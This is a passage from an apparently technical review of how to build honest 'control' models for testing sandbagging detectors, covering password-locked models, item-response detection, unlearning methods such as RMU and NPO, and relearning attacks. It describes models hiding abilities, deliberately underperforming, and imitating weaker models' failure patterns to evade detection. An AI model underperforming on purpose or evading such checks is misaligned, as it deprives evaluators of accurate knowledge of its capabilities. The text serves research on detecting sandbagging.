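Another choice is an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, like those that O'Brien and colleagues released. A checkpoint has the same architecture as the finished model, so a probe that reads the finished model's activations will at least run on it. A researcher can also adjust the match by choosing an earlier or later checkpoint, whereas a model family may come in only a few sizes. But an early checkpoint is less developed in every respect, and it usually predates the training that teaches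 a model to follow instructions.

An older model is easy to get but usually a poor match. Pairing Pythia with a DeepSeek model is a similar case, since the two have different developers and different training text. The mismatch did no harm in that experiment, which tested elicitation and needed only poor answers. But a detector trained to tell those two models apart could rely on many differences unrelated to hiding an ability.

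Researchers have to make sure that whichever model they pick is trying to do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that their weak models often made no meaningful attempt, so they first fine-tuned them on the strong model's answers. Without that step, a control model may score zero because it didn't try, even if it has the skill.

### Matching question by question

Two models can have the same average score and fail on quite different questions. Suppose each gets 60% right and their failures are unrelated. Both will be right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%, so they will agree on 52% by luck alone. A common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa:

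κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck).

If the two models agree on 90% of the questions, κ is 0.38 / 0.48, or about 0.79. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Models of equal ability can disagree a great deal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a method from human testing to language models. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and it sets the probability of success at

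P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Among 134 models, there are 8,911 possible pairs, and a 40-question test could not separate 41 of them on any of eight benchmarks. The two models in the median pair of those 41 still gave different results on 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. The benchmarks measured safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, so the exact figures may not apply to tests of ability. Still, 24 of the 41 pairs were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer, the kind of models a researcher looking for a control would consider.

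A detector can use the pattern of a model's failures. A truly weak model mostly passes the easy questions and fails the hard ones, so a model that does the reverse looks suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious on some questions only, then applied a statistic that measures how improbable a pattern of answers is. With the statistic set to raise false alarms on 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of the runs in which the instruction covered a single category of harm, but only 35% of those in which it covered everything.

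A hiding model that copies a real weak model's answers should be much harder to catch this way, because it fails in the same pattern as a model that really can't do the task. This is consistent with the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, in which the detection team had more trouble with models trained to imitate weaker models than with models trained to reproduce the effect of an instruction to underperform.

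The researcher should choose the control first, record its answer to every question, including which wrong answer it gives, and train the strong model to reproduce those answers unless the password is present. The researcher then compares the two models on questions that neither has seen. A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so perfect agreement is too much to expect. A sensible target is for the two models to agree as often as the control's answers match across two runs.

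Luck also makes single questions hard to classify. Finke and colleagues wanted flaws in code that a strong model could find and a weaker one, Qwen-3-8B, could not. They kept a hard example only if the weaker model found the flaw at most once in six attempts. But a model with a 25% chance of finding each flaw would meet that condition on 53% of examples, so any such filter lets in questions that the weak model can sometimes answer. They judged that success on single examples was too noisy for their model to learn a consistent rule from, so they sorted flaws by type instead, counting memory leaks, for instance, as hard. On the test examples, the weaker model found about 8% of the hard flaws and 91% of the easy ones. This suggests matching a control on types of question as well as single questions, and measuring the match with new attempts rather than those used to select the questions.

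### How much a small model can store

For plain facts there is a more principled reason to believe that a small model is unable, which is that it runs out of room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much room there is. They trained small models from scratch on random sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token from 2,048 possibilities. Each token then carries 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is

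bits stored = bits in the data − bits still needed to write out the data with the model's help.

The researchers calculated the second quantity from the probabilities the model assigns to the data, because the better the model predicts a sequence, the shorter the code needed to record it. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. One model with 1.06 million weights stopped at about 3.75 million bits, or about 5,300 sequences.

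Suppose a researcher invents a million people, gives each a random birth year from the same century, and trains a model with a million weights on the list. Each year takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to store, so the whole list takes about 6.6 million bits. The model has room for about 3.6 million. If it memorised as many years as would fit and guessed the rest, it would get about 55% right. A much larger model could learn the entire list and hide it behind a password. The small model would serve as a control, because its limited capacity would explain its wrong answers.

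The figure of 3.6 is an empirical estimate that varies with the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts in a form such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found about 2 bits per weight, even after compressing each weight to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for a different family of small models trained to memorise random labels. The million birth years are too many to store by any of these estimates. But Morris and colleagues point out that ordinary training may not find the best possible weights, so their measurement is a lower bound on capacity. A million weights of 16 bits each contain 16 million bits, which in principle could hold the list twice over. Trained models have stored far less than this, but that is an observation about training, not a proven limit. When Morris and colleagues doubled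 the precision of the weights to 32 bits, average storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

A model that cannot store the birth years may still pass a test on them. Each birth decade takes only 3.3 bits, so at 3.6 bits per weight the small model could learn every decade. Knowing the decade is enough to score about 87% on a multiple-choice test with three random wrong years per question. The researcher would have to make the model produce the exact year itself, or choose wrong answers from the same decade as the correct one.

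An early checkpoint of a large model lacks facts because its training stopped too soon. It still has room for more, so fine-tuning could teach it the missing years. The small model would have to lose some facts to gain others, which makes its inability unusually resistant to fine-tuning, though a prompt that contained the list would still let it answer.

The limit is of little use for the tests developers care about, because those tests cover few facts. The cloze version of WMDP-Bio has 1,076 questions with four possible answers each. Its answer key comes to 2,152 bits, which about 600 weights could store. No language model is too small for that, so if a small model fails the test, it fails because of what it learned in training.

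Storage limits don't apply to skills. A model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store a table of every sum of two three-digit numbers, which would have 810,000 entries of about 11 bits each and take more space than the list of birth years. Morris and colleagues use addition to explain why a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation. When they trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised until they were full and then came to rely more on general patterns. A small model with little room to memorise may therefore be better at a skill than its size suggests.

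### Small does not mean unable

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and added small random numbers to all the weights of each copy. They scored the copies on 200 practice questions, kept the best 50, and had those 50 vote on each test question. No copy was trained further in the usual sense. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's score from 39.9% to 54.1%.

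Their discussion of sandbagging gives a higher result, 61.2%, but their full results show that it comes from a related procedure that combines voting with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights over many rounds and move towards the ones that score well. Without voting, they reached only 42.6%, so most of the gain came from the vote.

Gan and Isola think the Qwen model was not hiding its ability. Their best evidence is OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform. It also improved, from 78.5% to 85.0% on the same kind of problem and from 31.3% to 59.3% on competition mathematics. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on sandbagging, although it doesn't show how Qwen's developers trained their model.

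Their other arguments are weaker. One is that sandbagging is generally thought to be a property of larger models, whereas their method also helps small ones. This may be true of deliberate sandbagging, but training can suppress an ability in a model of any size, and Greenblatt and colleagues put a password lock on models with only 18 million weights. Their second argument is that if a model knew the answers and only sometimes gave wrong ones, asking it repeatedly and taking the most common answer should recover them. In their tests, this raised the unaltered 0.5B model only to 41.0%.

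That last result did not hold up. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with the original code. They sampled 50 answers from the unaltered model, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took a vote. The table gives their results for GSM8K and for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

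| Model and task | One attempt | Vote of 50 answers, weights unchanged | Vote of 50 randomly altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 44.3% | 57.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.3% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 24.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7% | 56.1% | 53.5% |

On grade-school mathematics, the small model needed no change to its weights. Voting works because a single attempt always takes the most likely next word, so one early mistake can ruin it. Over 50 varied attempts, mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers, while sound attempts agree. Where plain voting did worse than the altered copies, as with the two smaller models on Countdown, Dufour and colleagues could still match or beat those copies without changing the weights. They made thousands of variants, each adding a fixed random bias to the model's score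 for each token, then selected and combined the best.

The selection step also cannot have taught the model much. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits of information from the practice questions, enough to store 60 of the invented birth years. The model is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic this way.

Gan and Isola are therefore probably right that nobody was hiding anything, but the ability was in the weights before they started. Some of the improvement was only in formatting. In their breakdown of the larger Qwen2.5-3B's gains on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from answers that were already right but in a format that the marking program rejected, and 12.3 came from problems that the original model had got wrong.

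A researcher who chose Qwen2.5-0.5B as a control for grade-school mathematics based on its single attempts would have mislabelled at least 13 of every 100 questions. Single attempts are even more misleading on Countdown. The 1.5B and 3B models do almost equally badly on one attempt, but after voting one solves a quarter of the puzzles and the other more than half. Researchers should therefore match models after giving both the same elicitation, and avoid controls whose scores rise steeply under it.

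Some models are weak enough to pass this check. Random changes and voting did not improve performance on Countdown for the 0.1-billion-weight version of GPT-2 or for models with no pretraining. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and differs from a modern model in almost every way that a detector could pick up.

### What a detector may learn instead

A detector that has to separate one large hiding model from one small honest one can succeed just by recognising either model, and it may need only their answers to do so. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 500 selected questions to models they had tested before and correctly identified 13 of 14 by comparing which questions each model passed or failed with the earlier results.

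A model's size also shows in its answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many weights a model has from the facts it knows, without access to the weights. A detector trained on mixed questions could pick up on how many facts a model knows, or on the small model's clumsier prose, and neither is related to hiding an ability.

Using a small model as the control can also make a detector seem less prone to false positives than it is. Tice and colleagues proposed a test for sandbagging that adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally harms performance, so a higher score afterwards suggests that the noise disrupted whatever was suppressing the model's ability. Gan and Isola made 500 noisy copies of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and counted how many did at least as well as the original on GSM8K. The share was 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights and 64% for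 the one with 32 billion. A researcher who checked for false positives only on the smallest model would have found none, and might then have wrongly concluded that a large model was sandbagging because its score rose.

Researchers can partly control for size by building models of several sizes that hide an ability, and pairing each with a weaker honest model. A detector that simply treats small models as honest will then miss the small ones that hide an ability. Researchers can also pad a small model with inactive weights so that its activation vectors are as long as the large model's, which lets the same probe run on both.

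However, padding changes only the shape. A large model that has never learned virology can still follow a question about viruses, connect it with the biology it does know, and perhaps register that something is missing. A small model may not even understand the question. A probe trained on small controls could therefore learn to treat poor understanding as the sign of honest failure. It would then tend to flag the large model as hiding its knowledge, because that model understands the question as well as a hiding model does. Researchers need a large model that lacks the subject, such as one of equal size trained on filtered data, to find out what the gap looks like inside a large model.

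## How unlearning methods change a model

Unlearning is meant to produce a full-sized control without a second pretraining. A researcher trains the model under study a little further, aiming to make it behave as if it had never read certain material. The result has the original's size and vocabulary and, if all goes well, its style and other abilities. Unlearning also takes little compute. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, regard retraining from scratch without the forget set as the best method in principle but often impractical. Their own experiments used a model with seven billion weights and ran on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were about the same size, and each needed a full pretraining.

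Whether an unlearned model really lacks the ability depends on how the extra training changes its internals, and the main methods change them in quite different ways.

### Making the right answer less likely

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the next word of its training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If x is a prompt, y is the answer the model should lose, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, training minimises

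L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x).

This quantity has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion lowers the loss by another 6.9, although no user would notice the second change. The updates don't weaken as the probability falls, either. Each update changes an answer's score in proportion to 1 − π(y|x), so the effect is strongest for answers the model has already stopped giving. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which the model moves steadily away from the original until it writes gibberish.

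Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA − average over the retain set of log π(y|x).

The extra term partly protects general performance, but the first term still has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. When they tried to remove 1% of the authors, it was at the sixth update that both methods came closest to a model retrained without those authors, and then both got drastically worse. Someone using either method would have to stop at the right moment, which varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

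Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is their remedy. With π₀ for the original model's probability and β for a positive constant, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log[1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β].

This loss can't fall below zero. Each update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β), which is 1 at the start. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once an answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start, so training concentrates on the answers the model still gives.

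When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed their statistical comparison with a retrained model while largely preserving general performance. Its wrong answers were fluent sentences of the usual form with incorrect facts, much as a model that had never read about the author might write, which is what a control needs. But passing the comparison means only that the two models' outputs did not differ significantly on that test. The model had also learned about these authors in five passes of fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may be harder to isolate.

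### Training on wrong answers

A researcher can also train the model to give some uninformed answer ỹ in place of the right one, by minimising

L_wrong = −average over the forget set of log π(ỹ|x).

The substitute answer can be "I don't know" or a plausible invention. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" tend to say it in response to common-sense questions too. Invented answers avoid this problem, but someone has to write them.

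This method looks like a poor way to make a control, because it is nearly the same as training a password-locked model, omitting only the good answers that go with the password. Those answers may help preserve the hidden ability, so the two cases aren't identical. But without them, the researcher has no password to test for a hidden ability, and little reason to think that training on the poor answers alone erased it.

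### Scrambling the signal: RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model with a loss computed only from its activations, not its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the benchmark. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which reads a list of numbers for every token, adds its own contribution, and passes the sum to the next layer.

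RMU targets one fairly early layer, ℓ. Write h(t) for the activations that leave layer ℓ for token t in the model being trained, and h₀(t) for those in an untouched copy. Then

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The vector u is a random list of numbers, scaled to length one, that the researchers draw once and keep fixed. The constant c sets the target size of the scrambled activations, and α sets how much weight to put on keeping activations on other text unchanged. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues used ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, with WikiText as the retain set. They tried between 150 and 500 updates.

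*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that the forget loss is the sum of the average forget-set activation's distance from c·u and the spread of individual activations around that average. Training therefore moves the activations toward c·u and closer together. At a loss of zero, the next layer would receive the same activation for every token in the forget set.

They illustrate this with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. Suppose the forget set covers this author, and a user asks the unlearned Zephyr-7B what the father did for a living. Of the model's 32 layers, RMU has changed only layers 5, 6 and 7, and within them only the feed-forward blocks, where models seem to keep much of their factual knowledge. The earlier layers process the question exactly as before. The changed layers then turn the activations of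 every token in the question into something close to 6.5u.

The remaining two dozen layers also have their original weights, including any that used to help produce "florist". In total, more than 90% of the model's weights are unchanged. But these layers now receive nearly the same input whether the question is about the father or the mother, so they can't produce different answers.

Li and colleagues at first steered activations in a direction typical of a novice. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger, so they switched to a random direction. They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such large inputs.

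RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology part of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, 31.2% is suspiciously low for a model that simply lacks the knowledge, because a model that knew no virology might well score higher through test-taking habits such as favouring the longest answer. RMU seems to have blocked these habits along with the knowledge. It also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects, from 52.4% to 25.9% (about chance) in introductory virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security.

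The choice of target vector can change the model in other ways too. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept. To find the vector for truthfulness, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones and used the direction it learned. They then trained Zephyr-7B to shift its forget-set activations in that direction. Its average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its score on one version of a truthfulness test rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With a random vector, the truthfulness score hardly changed. In another experiment, they used a vector pointing from negative towards positive sentiment, and the share of negative reviews that the model labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%.

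This is a problem for testing detectors, since many deception probes look for something like a truthfulness direction. A control model made by unlearning could score as unusually honest or dishonest only because of the vector its makers chose. Random vectors are safer, because Dang and colleagues prove that a vector drawn evenly from all directions is very unlikely to line up with any given concept. For activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Zephyr-7B, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 (on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment) is less than one in a hundred million.

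### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking as their point of comparison for filtering. Its developers, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built it to interrupt a model that has begun to write something harmful. It has no fixed target. It pushes each activation to be at right angles to what it used to be:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀(t), h(t)))

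retain loss = ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖.

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The maximum stops training from pushing them past a right angle. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. The researchers applied this at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B and trained small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights. On average across a range of attacks, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its conversation score barely changed.

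The rerouting loss can reach zero without destroying any information. For example, splitting the activations into pairs and replacing each pair (a, b) with (−b, a) produces a list that is always perpendicular to the original, because a × (−b) + b × a = 0. Reversing the swap recovers the original. Nothing suggests that training finds this solution, but the loss would not penalise it. RMU's forget loss is stricter, because when it reaches zero, the activations at layer ℓ contain nothing to recover.

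Circuit breaking also changes a model's activations in a detectable way. When Zou and colleagues ran the original and altered models on a harmful text, the activations matched closely at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10, where the altered model's activations were often much larger. They note that a probe could use this difference to detect when the circuit breaker has fired.

### The developers' case

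The developers of these methods mostly wanted to prevent misuse, and they make a good case for using them that way. A company that serves a model over the internet can apply unlearning as the last step before release, and its users can send prompts but can't alter the weights. A model that has only learned to refuse still produces harmful knowledge when someone tricks it into answering, whereas Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model has no useful knowledge to extract.

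To test this, the researchers used a computer search to find strings of characters that would make Yi-34B, a larger open model, answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. RMU also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on 122 especially sensitive, private biology questions about as much as on the public ones. Approved scientists could still use the original model under supervision.

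Li and colleagues also trained probes to pick the right answer from the unlearned models' activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, writing that because they change only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Fine-tuning brought the cybersecurity knowledge back, though the researchers had limited their claims to models whose users can't fine-tune them after unlearning.

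### Erasing an answer and blocking the route to it

An inability control needs the knowledge to be gone, not merely out of reach, though a company may not care about the difference. Test accuracy can't show which has happened. For a model to answer correctly, its early layers have to recognise what the question is about, later ones have to supply the fact, and the last have to turn it into words. A failure at any step lowers the score by the same amount, so a model that has lost the fact and a model that can't reach it may give identical answers to every question.

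RMU pulls forget-set activations towards c·u. Dang and colleagues tested a version whose target is h₀(t) + c·u, the original activation plus a constant. This target keeps all the information the later layers used to receive, because subtracting the constant restores the original activation exactly. Yet with a random u, training towards it lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, practically chance. Some information may still have been lost, since training presumably doesn't reach the target perfectly.

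The probes of Li and colleagues can't rule out that the knowledge is still in the weights either. A probe reads activations, and RMU scrambles the activations from layer 7 onwards. If a fact is stored in the weights of layer 15, it won't appear in any activation until layer 15 receives the input that retrieves it. A probe that finds the fact shows that the model still has it, but a probe may also find nothing because the scrambling kept that input from reaching layer 15.

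With other methods, probes do find the answers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that two methods, SCRUB and UNSIR, brought accuracy on the forgotten material to roughly zero, but in one comparison linear probes on the same models' activations still reached about 75% and 85%. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Training can make a model's final stage, which turns activations into words, insensitive to a fact, so that almost none of it shows in the output. How much of the fact remains in the activations depends only on the earlier layers.

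The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them predates most of these methods. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied networks small enough to examine in detail. In one experiment, they built a network that counted occurrences of one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training strings, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

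They found that fine-tuning usually makes a small change of this kind, which they call a wrapper, on top of an ability that stays intact. The wrapper was often in a handful of neurons, and removing them restored the network's performance on its old task. A little further training on the original data had the same effect. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. The evidence is limited to toy tasks and gentle fine-tuning, but RMU fits the description fairly well. Its wrapper is in the model's early layers, where its designers put it.

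Later studies of larger models found changes that are less clear-cut but still partial. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly alters the few directions along which activations vary most, and leaves the many directions with little variation unchanged.

Shkabrii and colleagues propose PINT, a method that targets the information more directly. It minimises a statistic that is zero only if the final layer's activations carry no information about the next word of the forgotten text. The activations don't have to collapse to a single point, so the model can still write sensibly. After PINT, a model asked about the florist and the game developer described them as an actor and a literature professor. Answers like these would suit a control much better than gibberish. Across eight tests, PINT gave the best average balance between forgetting and general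 performance. But the statistic covers only the last layer, so in principle a model could minimise it by recalling the fact in an earlier layer and discarding it at the end, which would be close to hiding it.

### When the whole model is damaged

Unlearning can also lower a score by making the model worse at everything. In the study by Li and colleagues, LLMU, a comparison method that relies on gradient ascent, made Zephyr-7B almost useless but left most of the targeted knowledge in place. It lowered the model's biology score by only four points but its MMLU score by 13, and the conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible mark.

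Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for such damage inside the models. For each weight, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to a small change in that weight. With F for the list of these sensitivities before unlearning and F′ for the list afterwards, they define

shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%.

They calculated the shift separately for forget-set text, related text that the model should keep, and general text from WikiText. An update that affected only the targeted knowledge would produce a large shift on the forget-set text and small shifts on the other two. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy the model lost.

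| Method | Shift, forget set | Shift, related text | Shift, general text | Accuracy lost, forget set | Accuracy lost, related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48% | 28% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29% | 16% |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 55% | 59% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55% | 57% |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference did best on the forget set, where both brought accuracy down to chance. But they also changed the model most on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the target. The size of the shift for gradient ascent on general text is very uncertain, with a margin of error as large as the estimate itself. Still, both models were clearly damaged, because they became at least a hundred times worse at predicting general text by the usual measure.

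RMU was the only one of the twelve methods that changed this model more on the forget set than on related text, and the margin was small. But on Zephyr-7B, RMU affected related text at least as much as its target, and on the larger Qwen3-32B it hardly changed anything. A researcher therefore has to measure each unlearned model rather than choose a method by its reputation. The shift also can't show whether knowledge is gone, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, because blocking a fact may change the sensitivities as much as erasing it does.

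General damage is especially misleading when researchers try to restore the lost knowledge. After Ataee and Triantafillou gave the unlearned models modest fine-tuning, the one treated with RMU regained about 27 percentage points on the forget set, while those treated with gradient ascent and gradient difference regained almost nothing. Those last two models were too damaged to recover, but from this result alone, the two crudest methods would seem to have truly erased the subject.

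## How much fine-tuning brings back

To check whether an unlearned model has really lost its knowledge, researchers can use a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model a little and test it again. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge never left the weights, since a model normally needs more training to learn a subject than to start using one it already knows. But nobody has a good standard for "fast". If a model regains its old score after 100 steps, the knowledge may have been hidden, or 100 steps may have been enough to learn it. A method that slows fine-tuning without erasing the knowledge would also pass this test.

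Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by measuring which facts come back instead of how quickly. They retrain the model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that can't be inferred from those.

### What it means to remove a fact

Their definition applies to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the year had been 1949 and the training text had reflected that, the trained weights would have been slightly different. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the weights it leaves don't depend on which year was correct. Those weights may still vary from run to run, because training involves chance, but not in a way that would let anyone infer the year.

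In symbols, let Y be the right answer, treated as a random quantity, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, I lies between 0 and 1 bit, reaching 1 bit if the weights fully determine the answer. For a model that refuses to discuss the WHO, I could still be 1 bit.

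Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, because that would require training many models in worlds with different facts. Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy after an attack. If the attacked model scores far above chance, and the attack could not have supplied the answers, the information was in the weights. A score near chance is weaker evidence that the information was absent, because a better attack might have recovered it.

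### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Test it on V.

Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, because the facts in T give no information about them. But it can undo hiding. If unlearning has given the model a general tendency to withhold or garble facts it still stores, the model has to lose that tendency to answer the questions in T, and it will then probably answer those in V as well. The attacker can also train for as long as seems useful, without having to justify a limit on the number of steps.

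Deeb and Roger built four datasets. The first pairs major twentieth-century events with their years. The second uses MMLU, whose subjects they sorted into ten categories with little overlap, putting four in T, one in V, and five in the retain set. For the third, they cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth consists of invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. In each dataset, T had 628 items and V had 157.

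Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. In the main results, unlearning could cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that a fact should be gone in every format. They summarise each result as

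recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the three datasets of facts from pretraining. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. The training length and settings were chosen to give the best score on V, which probably inflates the accuracies a little.

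The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract guessing. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-option questions. An unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% then scores about 57%, but a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38%. If we count only the margin above chance, the unlearned model has regained about 80% of what it lost.

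Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the dataset of events and years, the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. They also tried the attack on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, the model did as well as the original.

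Deeb and Roger tested whether the attack undoes only crude hiding. If a model concealed particular facts one by one, practice at answering T might do nothing for V. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Because the frozen layers still held the knowledge, they knew the model was hiding it. The model scored 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82% on the rest. Retraining on T quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

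This is about as good as a check on the method could be, but it covers only one way of hiding facts. The researchers expect their attack to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. The procedure also can't test skills, because nobody can split the ability to program into a T and a V that have nothing in common. It can show that a model meant as a control still knows its virology, but not that it can still write an exploit.

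### Facts that do seem to go away

On the random birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so these two methods had apparently removed most of the information, or hidden it too well for this attack to recover.

Deeb and Roger at first reported the opposite. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared. It is slightly alarming that a few repeated names could reverse the finding, which comes from a single dataset.

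Still, there is a plausible reason for it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues had found in small networks that fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, which further training easily reverses. Unlearning a fact learned in fine-tuning may only require undoing a shallow change, while a fact from pretraining may have appeared in hundreds of documents and be connected to much else that the model learned.

Many unlearning studies use facts added by fine-tuning, because the researchers then know exactly what the model learned and when. TOFU, the set of invented authors on which NPO did well, is one example. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can make a method look more thorough than it would be on facts from pretraining. Good results on these tests are also of limited use to someone who needs a control, because a researcher who adds the facts can keep a copy of the model from before they were added.

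### Ten examples, or none

A month before that paper, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, one they had trained with NPO, and one they had trained to prefer refusals to correct answers on the same hazardous subjects. They counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so that a refusal could not hide its knowledge.

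They then fine-tuned each model on 5 to 1,000 examples. Some came from the forget set, others from the retain set of general biology or from WikiText. The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
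| After removing directions from the activations, weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten examples of general biology can't contain the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions. The refusing model recovered slightly less than the RMU model, though it should have recovered much more easily if RMU had erased the knowledge and refusal training had only covered it up. The NPO model recovered the least, but it still regained about two thirds of what it had lost. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

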